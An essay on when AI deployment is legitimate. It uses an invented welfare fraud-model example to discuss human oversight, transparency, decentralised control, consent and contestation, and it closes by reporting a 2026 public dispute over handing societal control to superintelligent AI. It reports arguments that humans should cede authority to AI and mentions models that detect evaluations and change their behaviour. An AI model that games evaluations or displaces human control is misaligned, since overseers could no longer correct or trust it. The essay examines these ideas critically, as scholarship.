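# Human oversight, transparency, decentralised control and consent as conditions for legitimate AI deployment

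## What the four conditions are and what it would mean to require them

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a visa, a job interview or a benefit payment. *Deployment* means putting an AI system into use where it affects people, not building or training it. Scholars, regulators and campaigners often propose four conditions for a deployment to count as legitimate or beneficial: human oversight of the system, transparency to outsiders about how it works, decentralised control (no single party controls it) and consent from the people it affects. Each name covers several arrangements, and "required" has more than one meaning, so two people who both say that AI deployment requires human oversight may hold quite different views.

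In an invented example, a welfare agency receives 10,000 claims a day and buys a fraud-risk model from a single company. The model scores every claim, and if the score passes a threshold, the agency stops payment until the claimant proves the claim is honest. Each day 300 claims pass the threshold, 30 of them from honest people. The company is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the AI system. The agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it in its own work. The *affected persons* are all those whose interests a deployment changes, whether or not they use the system. Here they include the claimants, who don't use the model and mostly have probably never heard of it, the landlords waiting for their rent, and the taxpayers who fund the scheme.

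### Human oversight

Human oversight is the real ability of people to understand, correct, override or stop an AI system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists what the person in charge of oversight needs. They need causal power, which means that some action open to them has to change the outcome. They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to see that something is going wrong and what would help. Self-control is the capacity to decide and follow through, which hours of watching uneventful screens can wear away. Fitting intentions means that they want to reduce the risk. If a caseworker can click "release payment" but an overnight program stops the payment again because the score has not changed, Sterz and colleagues would call the button a pseudo-option.

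The agency can organise oversight around single decisions or around the whole system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes an example close to this case, in which a system that reviews welfare documents should alert a human operator, and hand over the case if necessary, when income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a cap on each operator's workload and, for decisions with heavy consequences such as a withdrawal of funds, independent checks by more than one person. At ten minutes a claim, having two people review each of the 300 stopped payments would take 100 hours a day, or about fourteen full-time caseworkers. Reading all 10,000 claims once at the same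 pace would take about 240 people, which would leave the agency with little need for the model.

For oversight of the whole system, the EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt everything on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal, and audits of a sample of decision logs, with 10% as the example rate. At the agency, a random 10% sample would contain 1,000 logs a day. About 30 of them would concern stopped payments, and about 3 of those would involve honest people. An auditor would probably spot a pattern within weeks, but about 27 honest people a day would fall outside the sample and go without their money. Auditing is therefore a poor substitute for case review if the aim is to protect today's claimants.

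Other writers classify oversight by the human's role. *Human in the loop* usually means that a person approves each decision, *human on the loop* that a person watches and can step in, and *human in command* that people decide whether and how to use the system at all. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats these labels as only partial descriptions of oversight, which also depends on people noticing when restraint is needed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges, as an objection to its own proposal, that inspection records and revision trails create an appearance of control whether or not anyone exercises it. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, its design is at fault and the deployer should keep it out of use until the design is fixed.

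### Transparency

Transparency is disclosure that lets outsiders know that a deployer uses a system, how the system works, what it did and who answers for it. The agency could disclose any one of these without the rest. It could state on the claim form that it uses the model, document the model's data and variables, publish monthly error rates, or name the responsible official so that claimants know where to complain. Error rates by district help a statistician, but they are of little use to a claimant who urgently needs to know why the money stopped and which document would restart it.

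Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, identifies two causes of opacity: the company may keep the model as a trade secret, or the model may be too statistically complex for even experts to follow. A contract clause could fix only the first. Where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri suggests substitutes: stable published principles on what the system will and will not do, short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also accepts an explanation of the decision system in place of an explanation of every decision, depending on the stakes and on what is feasible. On Lazar's view, the agency must be able to explain itself to the public when asked, at a level that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but it need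 not write a letter for each decision.

### Decentralised control

Decentralised control is a division of power over an AI system so that no party can set its terms alone. In a *centralised deployment*, one company or state sets the terms for everyone affected. People who want to decentralise may mean the ownership of the developer, the computers that run the model, the model itself, or the rules for its use, and these are easily confused. Forty municipalities could jointly own the fraud-model company and still leave one engineer to pick the threshold. Spreading the computation over many data centres would protect the agency against a power cut but change nothing for claimants. Open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that others can run and change it, would let each local office run its own version. A statute could forbid any change to the threshold without the approval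 of both the agency and a claimants' council, while the company still owned and ran everything. Joint control of the rules meets the definition directly, while shared ownership, computing or weights meet it only to the extent that they give someone else a say over the terms.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures power by its degree (how much one party can do to a person), its scope (how much of the person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people it covers). Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, could influence them by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Similarly, if the fraud-model company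 sells to twenty agencies, one badly chosen variable stops legitimate payments at all of them.

Dispersing control can leave no one overseeing the whole system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including American sentencing tools. Many independent jurisdictions use several different tools, so no single failure can compromise the whole country. Largely for the same reason, no body monitors the tools across states.

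### Consent

*Informed consent* is agreement by a person who understands the proposal and has a reasonable alternative. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) finds that automated decision systems often meet neither requirement. People cannot consent to a model they do not know about, and a claimant with no other income cannot turn down the only agency that pays benefits. A tick-box on the claim form might tell claimants about the model, but it would not give them an alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt add that the poorest people have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy depends on consent, illegitimate systems will affect them most.

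The agency could create an alternative by offering every claimant an assessment by a caseworker, with no delay and no penalty for choosing it. That would do much to make consent valid, but it would also undermine the fraud check, because anyone who expected the model to catch them would ask for the caseworker.

Consent by a group avoids this difficulty. *Democratic authorisation* is permission that a whole group gives through a procedure in which its members have equal influence. Lazar treats it as related to consent because both make permissible something that would otherwise be wrong, both are doubtful when people do not know what they are agreeing to, and people can withdraw either. But authorisation is collective, so it covers even the claimant who voted against the model. It also gives officials an authority that consent alone does not, so people have some reason to follow their instructions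 simply because officials gave them. Authorisation does not settle which group should decide, however. An electorate in which few people claim benefits might approve a threshold that claimants would reject.

### Legitimacy, belief and benefit

Legitimacy is the moral entitlement to hold and use a given power over others. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief, among those subject to a power, that its holder has it rightfully, whether or not they do. Much writing on AI uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy. Abiri does so explicitly, following a sociological tradition that goes back to Max Weber, and observes that social media platforms faced a crisis of acceptance even though they gave people far more access to an audience, because the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

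Still, people's belief that an institution is entitled to its authority is poor evidence that it is. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, points out that people may recognise a government's authority because its leader is charismatic, which doesn't show whether its actions are justifiable. Stone and Mittelstadt think the gap between belief and entitlement is especially wide for automated systems, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, computed results look objective, and trade secrecy hides the information people need to make an informed judgement. If 80% of the agency's claimants say in a survey that they trust it, but they have never heard of the model, the figure is no evidence about the model. Stone and Mittelstadt do not want to discard perceived legitimacy, though, because firms depend on public support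 and activists can use the loss of it to force them to change.

A deployment is beneficial when it leaves people better off on balance, but a beneficial deployment can also be illegitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a careful investor whose friend spends on impulse. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to manage it. Similarly, suppose the model catches more fraud than the agency's inspectors used to and stops fewer honest payments. That is a benefit, but it doesn't establish whether the company has the right to decide what counts as suspicious.

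### Who, how and for what ends

Lazar divides the moral questions about power into three: who holds it, how they use it, and for what ends. Stone and Mittelstadt build on this division but use the word "legitimacy" differently. Lazar uses it for the question of how power is used and calls the question of who holds it one of "proper authority", while Stone and Mittelstadt tie legitimacy to who holds power. Defining legitimacy as the entitlement to hold *and use* a power covers both questions.

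On the question of "who", the agency already has some legitimacy because the law lets it investigate fraud, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a power with a legitimate basis does not need a second one. They are concerned with new relations of power. The purchase created one, because the company previously had no influence over anyone's benefits and its choice of variables now helps decide whose payments stop.

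Consent and democratic authorisation concern who may hold power, because they are ways of acquiring a right to it. Decentralised control only partly addresses that question. It changes how many parties hold power, but ten companies that nobody authorised have no more right to it than one. Human oversight concerns how power is used, because it constrains what the holders can do. So does *contestation*, the ability to challenge a decision or rule and have someone review and correct it.

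Stone and Mittelstadt also put transparency under "how", but an example from Lazar suggests that it bears on "who" as well. A town secretly uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town tried to confer authority and failed, because authority partly consists in people being able to know about it. If that is right, a secret contract between the agency and the company weakens the case for legitimacy on "who" as well as on "how".

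None of the four conditions limits the purposes for which AI is used. An agency could have attentive caseworkers, full disclosure, shared control of the rules and the support of a large majority, and still use the model to drive an unpopular minority off benefits.

### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. First, the actor must give the forum information about its conduct, including explanations and justifications. Second, there is debate, in which the forum can question the actor. Third, the forum can pass judgment, after which the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to a fine or a call for a minister's resignation. This definition is narrower than common usage, which often treats openness or consultation as accountability.

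By this standard, an agency that posts error rates on its website is transparent but not yet accountable, since no forum has to question it. Consulting claimants before the purchase does not make it accountable either, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. Bovens also describes the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. The agency blames the score, the company says it only recommended a threshold, and the caseworker says they followed instructions. Adding a human reviewer can make this worse, and the EDPS warns deployers against using one to deflect accountability. Rost applies the three elements to sentencing tools and finds that trade secrets block the information and that no structured forum requires developers or jurisdictions to justify errors. Judgment partly works, since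 several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn tools after criticism.

### Three meanings of "required"

Someone who calls a condition required may mean that it is part of what "beneficial" means. Life under a power that nobody can question would then be worse in itself, even if the payments arrived promptly. Lazar takes this type of view about equality, holding that people do not stand in equal relations if they cannot tell whether those in power treat them as equals. Measuring fraud could not refute this view, because it is not a claim about effects. A critic has to dispute the values behind it or object that it builds the conclusion into a definition. Rost similarly treats accountability and five other properties as necessary for legitimate authority.

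The demand may instead be practical, made because the condition reliably leads to good results. Sterz and colleagues treat oversight this way, as a tool for reducing risk. Evidence can then show that a requirement is unjustified. Suppose the fourteen caseworkers release 3 of the 30 honest claims each day, but also release 20 fraudulent ones. The agency might do better to spend their salaries on improving the model.

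A requirement can also guard against error when nobody can be sure of the results. The figure of 30 honest people was an assumption, and a real agency would not know whether the number was 30 or 90. It would learn of a mistake when a claimant proved one, and its records would not distinguish honest claimants who gave up from fraudsters who dropped their claims. Appeals, audits and a working stop button are therefore worth having even after a run of good results, just as a fire door is worth having in a building that has never burned. Good results are only weak evidence against them. These safeguards do depend on some way of checking decisions independently of the system, such as a caseworker telephoning the claimant's employer. Rost argues that this kind of checking weakens as systems outstrip the people who oversee them, and points to recent models that detect an evaluation and adjust their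 behaviour. Disclosing everything inside such a model would not solve the problem.

Each kind of evidence suits some of these meanings better than others. Philosophical argument can test whether a condition belongs to the meaning of benefit or legitimacy, but not how often tired caseworkers catch mistakes. An experiment can measure that, within limits. If researchers randomly choose which caseworkers see the score before reading the file, a large enough difference in errors between the two groups very likely comes from seeing it, though volunteers who judge invented claims have less to lose than officials do. Statutes record what legislators demanded, which is some evidence of what a political community has authorised but almost none that the duty works. Measurements of deployed systems, such as counts of what developers disclose, can establish whether a condition is present but are a poor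 guide to its effects.

Case reports trace how a failure happened. They come mostly from deployments that went wrong, often with several safeguards missing at once, so it is hard to tell which missing safeguard caused the harm. Comparing cases helps somewhat, but Rost concedes that a comparison of six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions. Surveys measure perceived legitimacy. If most claimants wanted a person to review every stopped payment, the agency would have good reason to expect trouble without that review, but it still would not know whether the review helped the 30.

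## Philosophical arguments on whether good results are enough

Suppose the welfare agency runs a careful trial and finds that an improved fraud model, left alone, stops 5 honest claims a day. When caseworkers can overrule it in either direction, the number rises to 12, because they also stop payments the model would have allowed, without catching any more fraud. Human review now makes claimants worse off, so anyone who still wants it needs a reason that does not depend on results. Political philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether such reasons exist, though they have mostly been discussing states rather than software.

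### Does competence give a right to decide?

Joseph Raz, Richard Arneson and Christopher Wellman all tie legitimacy to results. As Stone and Mittelstadt summarise the position, a power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would do so better. Raz treats authority as a service and argues that people have good reason to follow it if they would then act better, by standards that already apply to them, than if they relied on their own judgment. Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, so democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. Wellman argues that a state may coerce people because everyone would be in danger without one, much as a passer-by may take a stranger's boat to rescue someone who is drowning.

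On these views, the trial is almost enough to show that the agency should let the model decide, and that it doesn't need a vote or signed consent from claimants first.

A. John Simmons, Niko Kolodny and Seth Lazar deny that this follows. Results can show that a power is worth having, but not that a particular person or company is entitled to it. Stone and Mittelstadt agree, and give the example of an investor whose impulsive friend has $10,000. The money would grow to $15,000 if the investor managed it and shrink to $8,000 if the friend did. The investor guesses the friend's password and moves the money. The friend ends up $7,000 better off but can still complain that the investor did not have permission, and a bigger profit would not answer that complaint.

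The example is less decisive than it looks, because the money belongs to the friend. Raz can accept the complaint, since he makes an exception for matters in which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well, and one's own savings are plausibly such a matter. That exception doesn't cover whether a benefit claim is honest. Claimants cannot judge their own claims, so somebody else has to, and it would be odd to ignore that one of two outsiders makes fewer mistakes. The example shows only that being good at a decision doesn't entitle someone to take it from whoever it belongs to. The decision about benefits belongs to officials who answer to a legislature, and a company with a better model has no more right to take it from them than the investor had to use the password.

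Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that good results can sometimes justify exercising power without the right to it. The apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still permissible, all things considered, for it to enforce the law against murder. By the same reasoning, the agency may be right to run the model tomorrow even if nobody has properly authorised the company's part in it, since otherwise seven more honest people will go without their money. Both camps can then agree that the agency should run the model, while disagreeing about whether it still owes claimants something afterwards.

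### A machine that governs better than people

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman takes the results argument to its extreme by imagining an "algocrat", a system that would read everything ever digitised and make policy on its own judgment of justice and the common good. It would know what citizens want but would not have to follow their wishes.

Lechterman tests several defences of democracy against the algocrat, a hypothetical AI ruler. People who value democracy only for its results would have no objection to a system that was free of bias, safe from hackers and reliably better at governing. They would have to regard handing power to it as a moral obligation. People who value democracy as an expression of equality object to kings because a king ranks above everyone else. That objection does not apply to the algocrat, which is not a member of society and asks for no privileges. The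 remaining defence is self-determination. Citizens could not see the laws as their own work, and would feel like strangers in the world those laws created. Lechterman is unsure how heavily this should weigh against a dramatic reduction in injustice.

The equality defence seems stronger than Lechterman allows, because it fails only if no person controls the algocrat. If a company can retrain the system, the company's engineers outrank everyone else, but if nobody can retrain it, nobody can correct it.

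It can also be hard to say whether the machine gets better results. The trial at the agency was an easy case because the model made fewer mistakes without letting more fraud through. Usually one result improves at the expense of another. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives the example of a bank whose credit model rejects some reliable borrowers because the bank cares more about avoiding bad loans than about judging every applicant correctly. Someone has to choose what counts as better before anyone can say that this model decides better than a loan officer, and good results can't settle who should make that choice.

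Susienka's main argument is that even if an AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts, a person facing a life sentence, or an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision by someone who understands what it means for a human life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" and treats it as a form of respect that outsourcing the decision to a machine denies people. Judges and doctors who hand over their hardest decisions also stop exercising the capacities those decisions require. Susienka concludes that people are entitled to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and leaves it to public deliberation to determine which.

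This argument is most convincing where the human alternative is a judge who has heard the defendant. A caseworker with ten minutes per claim bears very little of the moral weight of a decision, and in the trial, having caseworkers decide would leave seven more honest people a day without money. Many of them would presumably rather have the payment than a human decision, and the agency could ask them.

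### The limits of individual consent

Stone and Mittelstadt examine consent before any other basis for legitimacy, because permission would have fully answered the friend's complaint and because private companies normally acquire powers over people by contract.

Opacity hinders *informed* consent. Disclosure could deal with secrecy, but the technical obstacle is harder to remove. A model may combine millions of interdependent features, and the available methods either simplify the whole model or explain a single output. Claimants would also need to know what data the company trained the model on, how the agency fits the score into its other procedures, and how this is likely to affect them. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some people will never understand enough to consent meaningfully, even if explanation methods improve a great deal.

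A lack of alternatives gets in the way of *voluntary* consent, and not only where there is a single provider, such as the benefits agency. Sometimes every provider in a sector uses similar systems, so changing banks makes no difference. Or an alternative exists that people can't practically reach, such as a school without algorithmic admissions in a distant town. In each case the service is too important to give up. Where it matters less, going without is a reasonable alternative, and for that reason Stone and Mittelstadt allow that consent may legitimate low-stakes systems. Someone who dislikes a film service's recommendations can cancel the subscription. (The recommender may be just as hard to understand as the fraud model, but people presumably need to understand less when they have less to lose.)

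Weaker kinds of consent are easier to find. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish explicit consent from *tacit* consent, which people give through their conduct, and *hypothetical* consent, which reasonable people would give under impartial conditions. A claimant who fills in the form would tacitly consent to the model. In what became the standard objection to tacit consent, David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a man who wakes up aboard a ship does not accept the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Chung and Schiff observe that consent in digital settings is often just passive data collection, without the reflective endorsement that democratic theorists have in mind.

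Perfect consent forms would still leave a problem of numbers. Suppose that each of the 10,000 claimants understands the model, has a real alternative, and refuses with a probability of only 0.001, independently of the others. Each then agrees with probability 0.999, and the probability that all of them agree is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. On average ten people refuse. With 100 claimants the chance of unanimity would be about 90%, and with 1,000 about 37%. To make it an even bet among 10,000, each person's probability of refusing would have to fall to about 1 in 14,000.

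This result depends heavily on the assumption that the claimants decide independently. If they all follow the advice of 100 local associations, each of which refuses with probability 0.001, the chance of unanimity is back at 90%, but then the associations are really making the decision.

The ten refusals do no harm for some purposes, because the agency can send those ten people to a caseworker and score everyone else, as long as the fraudsters don't all refuse too. But the threshold, the choice of company and the list of variables are the same for everyone. If these need everyone's consent, one claimant can block what the other 9,999 want and keep the old procedure in place, even though nobody consented to that procedure either.

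### Public reason

Hypothetical consent does not require counting who has actually agreed. John Rawls based his account of legitimacy on a version of it, in which power is legitimate if its holders use it in accordance with a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. The justification has to rest on *public reasons*, which draw on widely shared beliefs and uncontroversial science. Equal political rights and the rule of law count as public reasons, but religious doctrines do not because reasonable people disagree about them. Reuben Binns has proposed that public reasons could also give people common ground with those who make algorithmic decisions about them when the two disagree.

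Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reasons can settle enough questions about AI. Rawls required such reasons only for constitutional fundamentals, because shared beliefs are rich enough there to give answers. AI deployments raise questions too detailed for shared beliefs to answer. Suppose the agency could raise the threshold of its original model so that it stopped 150 payments a day instead of 300, and the number of honest people affected fell from 30 to 6. That would spare 24 honest claimants a day but let through 126 more fraudulent claims. Public reasons rule out a stricter threshold for people of one religion, but they don't settle whether this trade is worth making, because the answer depends on how one weighs an honest claimant's missed rent payment against public money.

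There are exceptions. Stone and Mittelstadt, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, note that some systems may shape major institutions so deeply that questions about them become constitutional. Members of a single profession may also share enough beliefs to settle the details among themselves, but credit scoring, health care and criminal justice mostly affect people who lack that level of agreement.

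### Democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt are "cautiously optimistic" about voting, which requires neither unanimity nor shared reasons. People who live together can't avoid limits on their freedom, but they can object when some of them set the limits for the others. A procedure that gives everyone equal influence removes that objection, though it doesn't guarantee that the resulting model will be fair or accurate.

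One worry is that millions of people cannot vote on every AI system, and elected representatives have more influence than the people who elect them. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow Kolodny's answer that representatives should remain beholden to voters, who choose them, choose between their policies and can contest what they do in office. Rich and well-educated people also have more influence than others in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a flawed procedure still confers some unless it falls too far short of equal influence.

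One reply to the objection that voters know little about machine learning is that a legislature could set limits on fraud models and leave the technical decisions to experts. Legislators already treat insurance companies this way. They set capital requirements and forbid discrimination, and insurers set their prices within those limits.

This is persuasive for the choice of statistical method but less so for the threshold, which determines how many honest people go without money, even though it looks like a technical setting. If legislators left the threshold to the company, the company would make the choice that reasonable people disagree about. Legislators could instead cap wrongful stops at, say, ten a day and let the company find the best model within the cap, although somebody independent would have to count the wrongful stops.

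### Explanation and familiar forms

Voters can only authorise what they know about, which is one reason to accept Lazar's duty of explanation. As Abiri describes it, those who design and deploy AI systems owe their publics reasons that would let a reasonable person determine that the power over them is legitimate.

Someone who judges AI by its results may find a duty to explain its decisions excessive. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and its record was reason enough. But patients could refuse aspirin, and a claimant can learn little from a system's good record about who chose the variables or whether the agency also passes the scores to the immigration police. The duty gets harder to meet as models improve, at least if they outperform people by using patterns that nobody can follow. Abiri accepts published principles for the whole system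 as a substitute, so an account of the system's purpose, its limits and the people responsible for it would have to compensate for the missing explanations.

Abiri is concerned with perceived legitimacy and proposes three principles for securing it:

- *Integration* means making the rules for AI in places that people already recognise as entitled to make rules, such as a legislature, a regulator or a professional body. The rule-makers publish their reasons, and people can petition for changes and expect a reply.
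- *Familiarity* means putting the rules in forms that people can learn to use. Abiri suggests a plain-language rulebook with stable categories, a log of changes, and one public register where everyone knows to look.
- *Contestation* means that people can get a second look from an impartial body, with short published deadlines. The reviewers can see the model if the case turns on it, and their findings can change the rule as well as the decision.

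For the agency, this might mean a statute stating the model's purpose, a rulebook that claimants can read at the counter, and an appeal in which its silence does not count as a refusal.

People may accept power on these grounds even when its holder has no right to it. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in China, where legal forms made respondents more accepting of even controversial policies such as online censorship, without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Abiri warns against publishing policies and setting up review boards that constrain nobody. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, gives reasons for its opinions and can make those decisions less arbitrary, but Abiri thinks it cannot justify Meta having such power over public speech. Integration comes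 closest to establishing a right to make the rules, because it moves rule-making to a body that already has that right.

### Contestation as an alternative to consent

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people outside AI companies should be able to challenge the companies' decisions together, whether or not the companies consult them. Polls show what most people prefer and can miss a threat that only a minority faces. Citizens' panels may reach agreement because some people were absent, or because the company kept awkward questions off the agenda. Cohen and Suzor also point out that people disagree about what the public interest is and that general-purpose models keep acquiring new uses, so no single consultation could settle the matter. If outsiders can challenge a company at any time, it has a continuing reason to respond to them.

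To challenge an AI system effectively, people need to be able to organise. Most existing appeals deal with one complaint at a time, so if a system wrongly stops payments to 30 claimants, they file 30 appeals and nobody examines the threshold the system used. A claimants' union could challenge the threshold itself, but only if a law limits what the agency may do, because a court needs a rule to apply. Challengers also need information that does not come from the company behind the system, for example from audits in which outsiders take part.

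Cohen and Suzor's remaining condition is a separation of powers among many partly independent bodies that check one another, such as internal auditors whom the company cannot dismiss at will. They contrast this with OpenAI in late 2023, when the non-profit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear and persuasive reasons, and then had to take him back under pressure from staff and investors. They argue that a body with a simple power to dismiss has no formal incentive to explain how it uses that power.

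Contestation avoids the unanimity problem. The ten claimants who would refuse can't block the model, but they can make the agency defend it, and if their objection is good, they may get the model changed for everyone. But most challenges come after the harm, and they take time and money that people without a benefit payment rarely have. A successful challenge can also show that the company has no right to its role, but it can't give that right to anyone else. Contestation therefore works better alongside democratic authorisation than as a replacement for it.

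### Does AI create any new need for authorisation?

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, rejects the idea that AI calls for more public participation. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) summarise his argument in *Beyond Participatory AI* in order to answer it. He argues that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may produce worse decisions. AI would provide one if it coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into new systems of cooperation, but Himmelreich thinks it does none of these. In his view, AI is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as courts and public administration. A welfare agency, for instance, could stop people's payments before it used AI. He attributes any pervasive effects to the underlying social structures.

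Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive in a broader sense, because banks, hospitals and courts have built it so deeply into their work that people in modern societies can no longer opt out. They add that nobody can separate the technology's effects from society's, because developers build values into a system, for instance by defining what counts as fair, and its use reinforces those values. Their reply has some merit, but this broad sense of coercion would also cover electricity and double-entry bookkeeping, which people can't opt out of either, and few would say that these need a vote.

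Stone and Mittelstadt have a better reply, which is that a change in the parties or in the kind of power creates a new relation that needs legitimation, even if it is no more coercive than the old one. The agency's purchase created such a relation. This argument also needs a limit, or every change of software supplier would need new legitimation. A sensible limit is to require it only when the new party makes substantive choices about policy, such as picking the variables in the fraud model, and not when it does work like printing the agency's letters.

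Himmelreich has a point that involving everyone takes a lot of time. A two-hour meeting for all 10,000 claimants would take 20,000 hours, while a panel of 40 claimants that met for 25 hours would take 1,000. Maas and Moreno Inglés don't want everyone to take part either. They favour representative groups with real decision-making power, including the power to refuse a system altogether, and think this is worth the expense. Himmelreich supports a deliberative approach to governing AI, and Stone and Mittelstadt endorse his suggestion of using existing legislatures and regulators. The main remaining dispute is whether a developer needs fresh permission when the deployer already has a legal mandate.

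### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about transferring power from humans to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they argue that if an AI has proved better than any human at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to keep control from it. They cite self-driving cars as an example, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer.

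Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview about decisions that lives and safety depend on, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also spoken of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people then make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

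Rival executives rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei responded on the day the Axios report appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that carries out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", a criticism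 that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

In his reply, Amodei plainly states the entitlement view, and his distinction resembles the insurance example. A self-driving car may steer better than its passenger, but the passenger chooses the destination and a legislature sets the speed limit. On this reading, the February remark need not conflict with the November one. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with this reading. Mills reports that he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.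 He added that their judgment could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The distinction is easy to blur even at the small scale of the fraud model, where scoring a claim is a task but choosing the threshold is a matter of policy.

Two weeks before the Axios report, the writer Ruxandra Teslo asked where consent comes into such plans. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule permanently. The employee said this was "not my preferred outcome" but better than everybody dying. Teslo finds it "difficult to see what democracy would mean in such a world", or at what point most of humanity would agree to it. The essay also criticises the blogger Scott Alexander's proposal to wait until "we" are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then "let it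 choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was fully aligned. It is also unclear who "we" are. If "we" means the people who built the system, Alexander's proposal has the same gap as the investor's use of the password, even if the AI turns out as they hoped.

Others doubt the denials or think they matter little. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, though this is one observer's guess, not a survey result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most companies know people do not want a handover but have nothing better to offer. The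 only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that is not at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. The matter is still a research question at OpenAI, where Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, asks how a free society should change to preserve individual rights and agency.

A referendum would not necessarily make a handover of control to an AI system legitimate. People can withdraw consent and authorisation, and on Kolodny's account representatives have authority partly because voters can contest what they do. If voters gave control to a system that nobody could overrule, they would give up the power to vote on the question again, and people born later would live under a ruler they had not chosen and could not dismiss. A handover that voters could reverse is easier to defend, but they would need to understand enough to notice when it was going wrong and have enough power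 to stop it. Sterz and colleagues require the same two things of a person who oversees a single machine.

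## Arguments for and against central control of AI

People still set the terms on which AI systems run, and for the most capable systems those people work at a handful of companies. Critics argue that centralised deployment undermines consent and accountability, however well the systems work. Their opponents reply that if societies spread control widely enough, nobody can be held accountable. To test both claims, suppose the company behind the fraud model now runs it on its own servers for twenty agencies, each with 10,000 claimants, and sets one threshold for all of them. The company is the *operator*, the party that sets the terms in a centralised deployment.

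### Terms that claimants never agreed to

Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, object that the present arrangement puts "an unreasonable burden on a small group of individuals", who deploy AI for the rest of the world. They add that large companies take value, without consent, from the people who produce data. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, similarly describes a crisis of procedural legitimacy, in which people have no meaningful influence over decisions that affect them, and a crisis of structural legitimacy, in which a few companies control powerful systems with little oversight.

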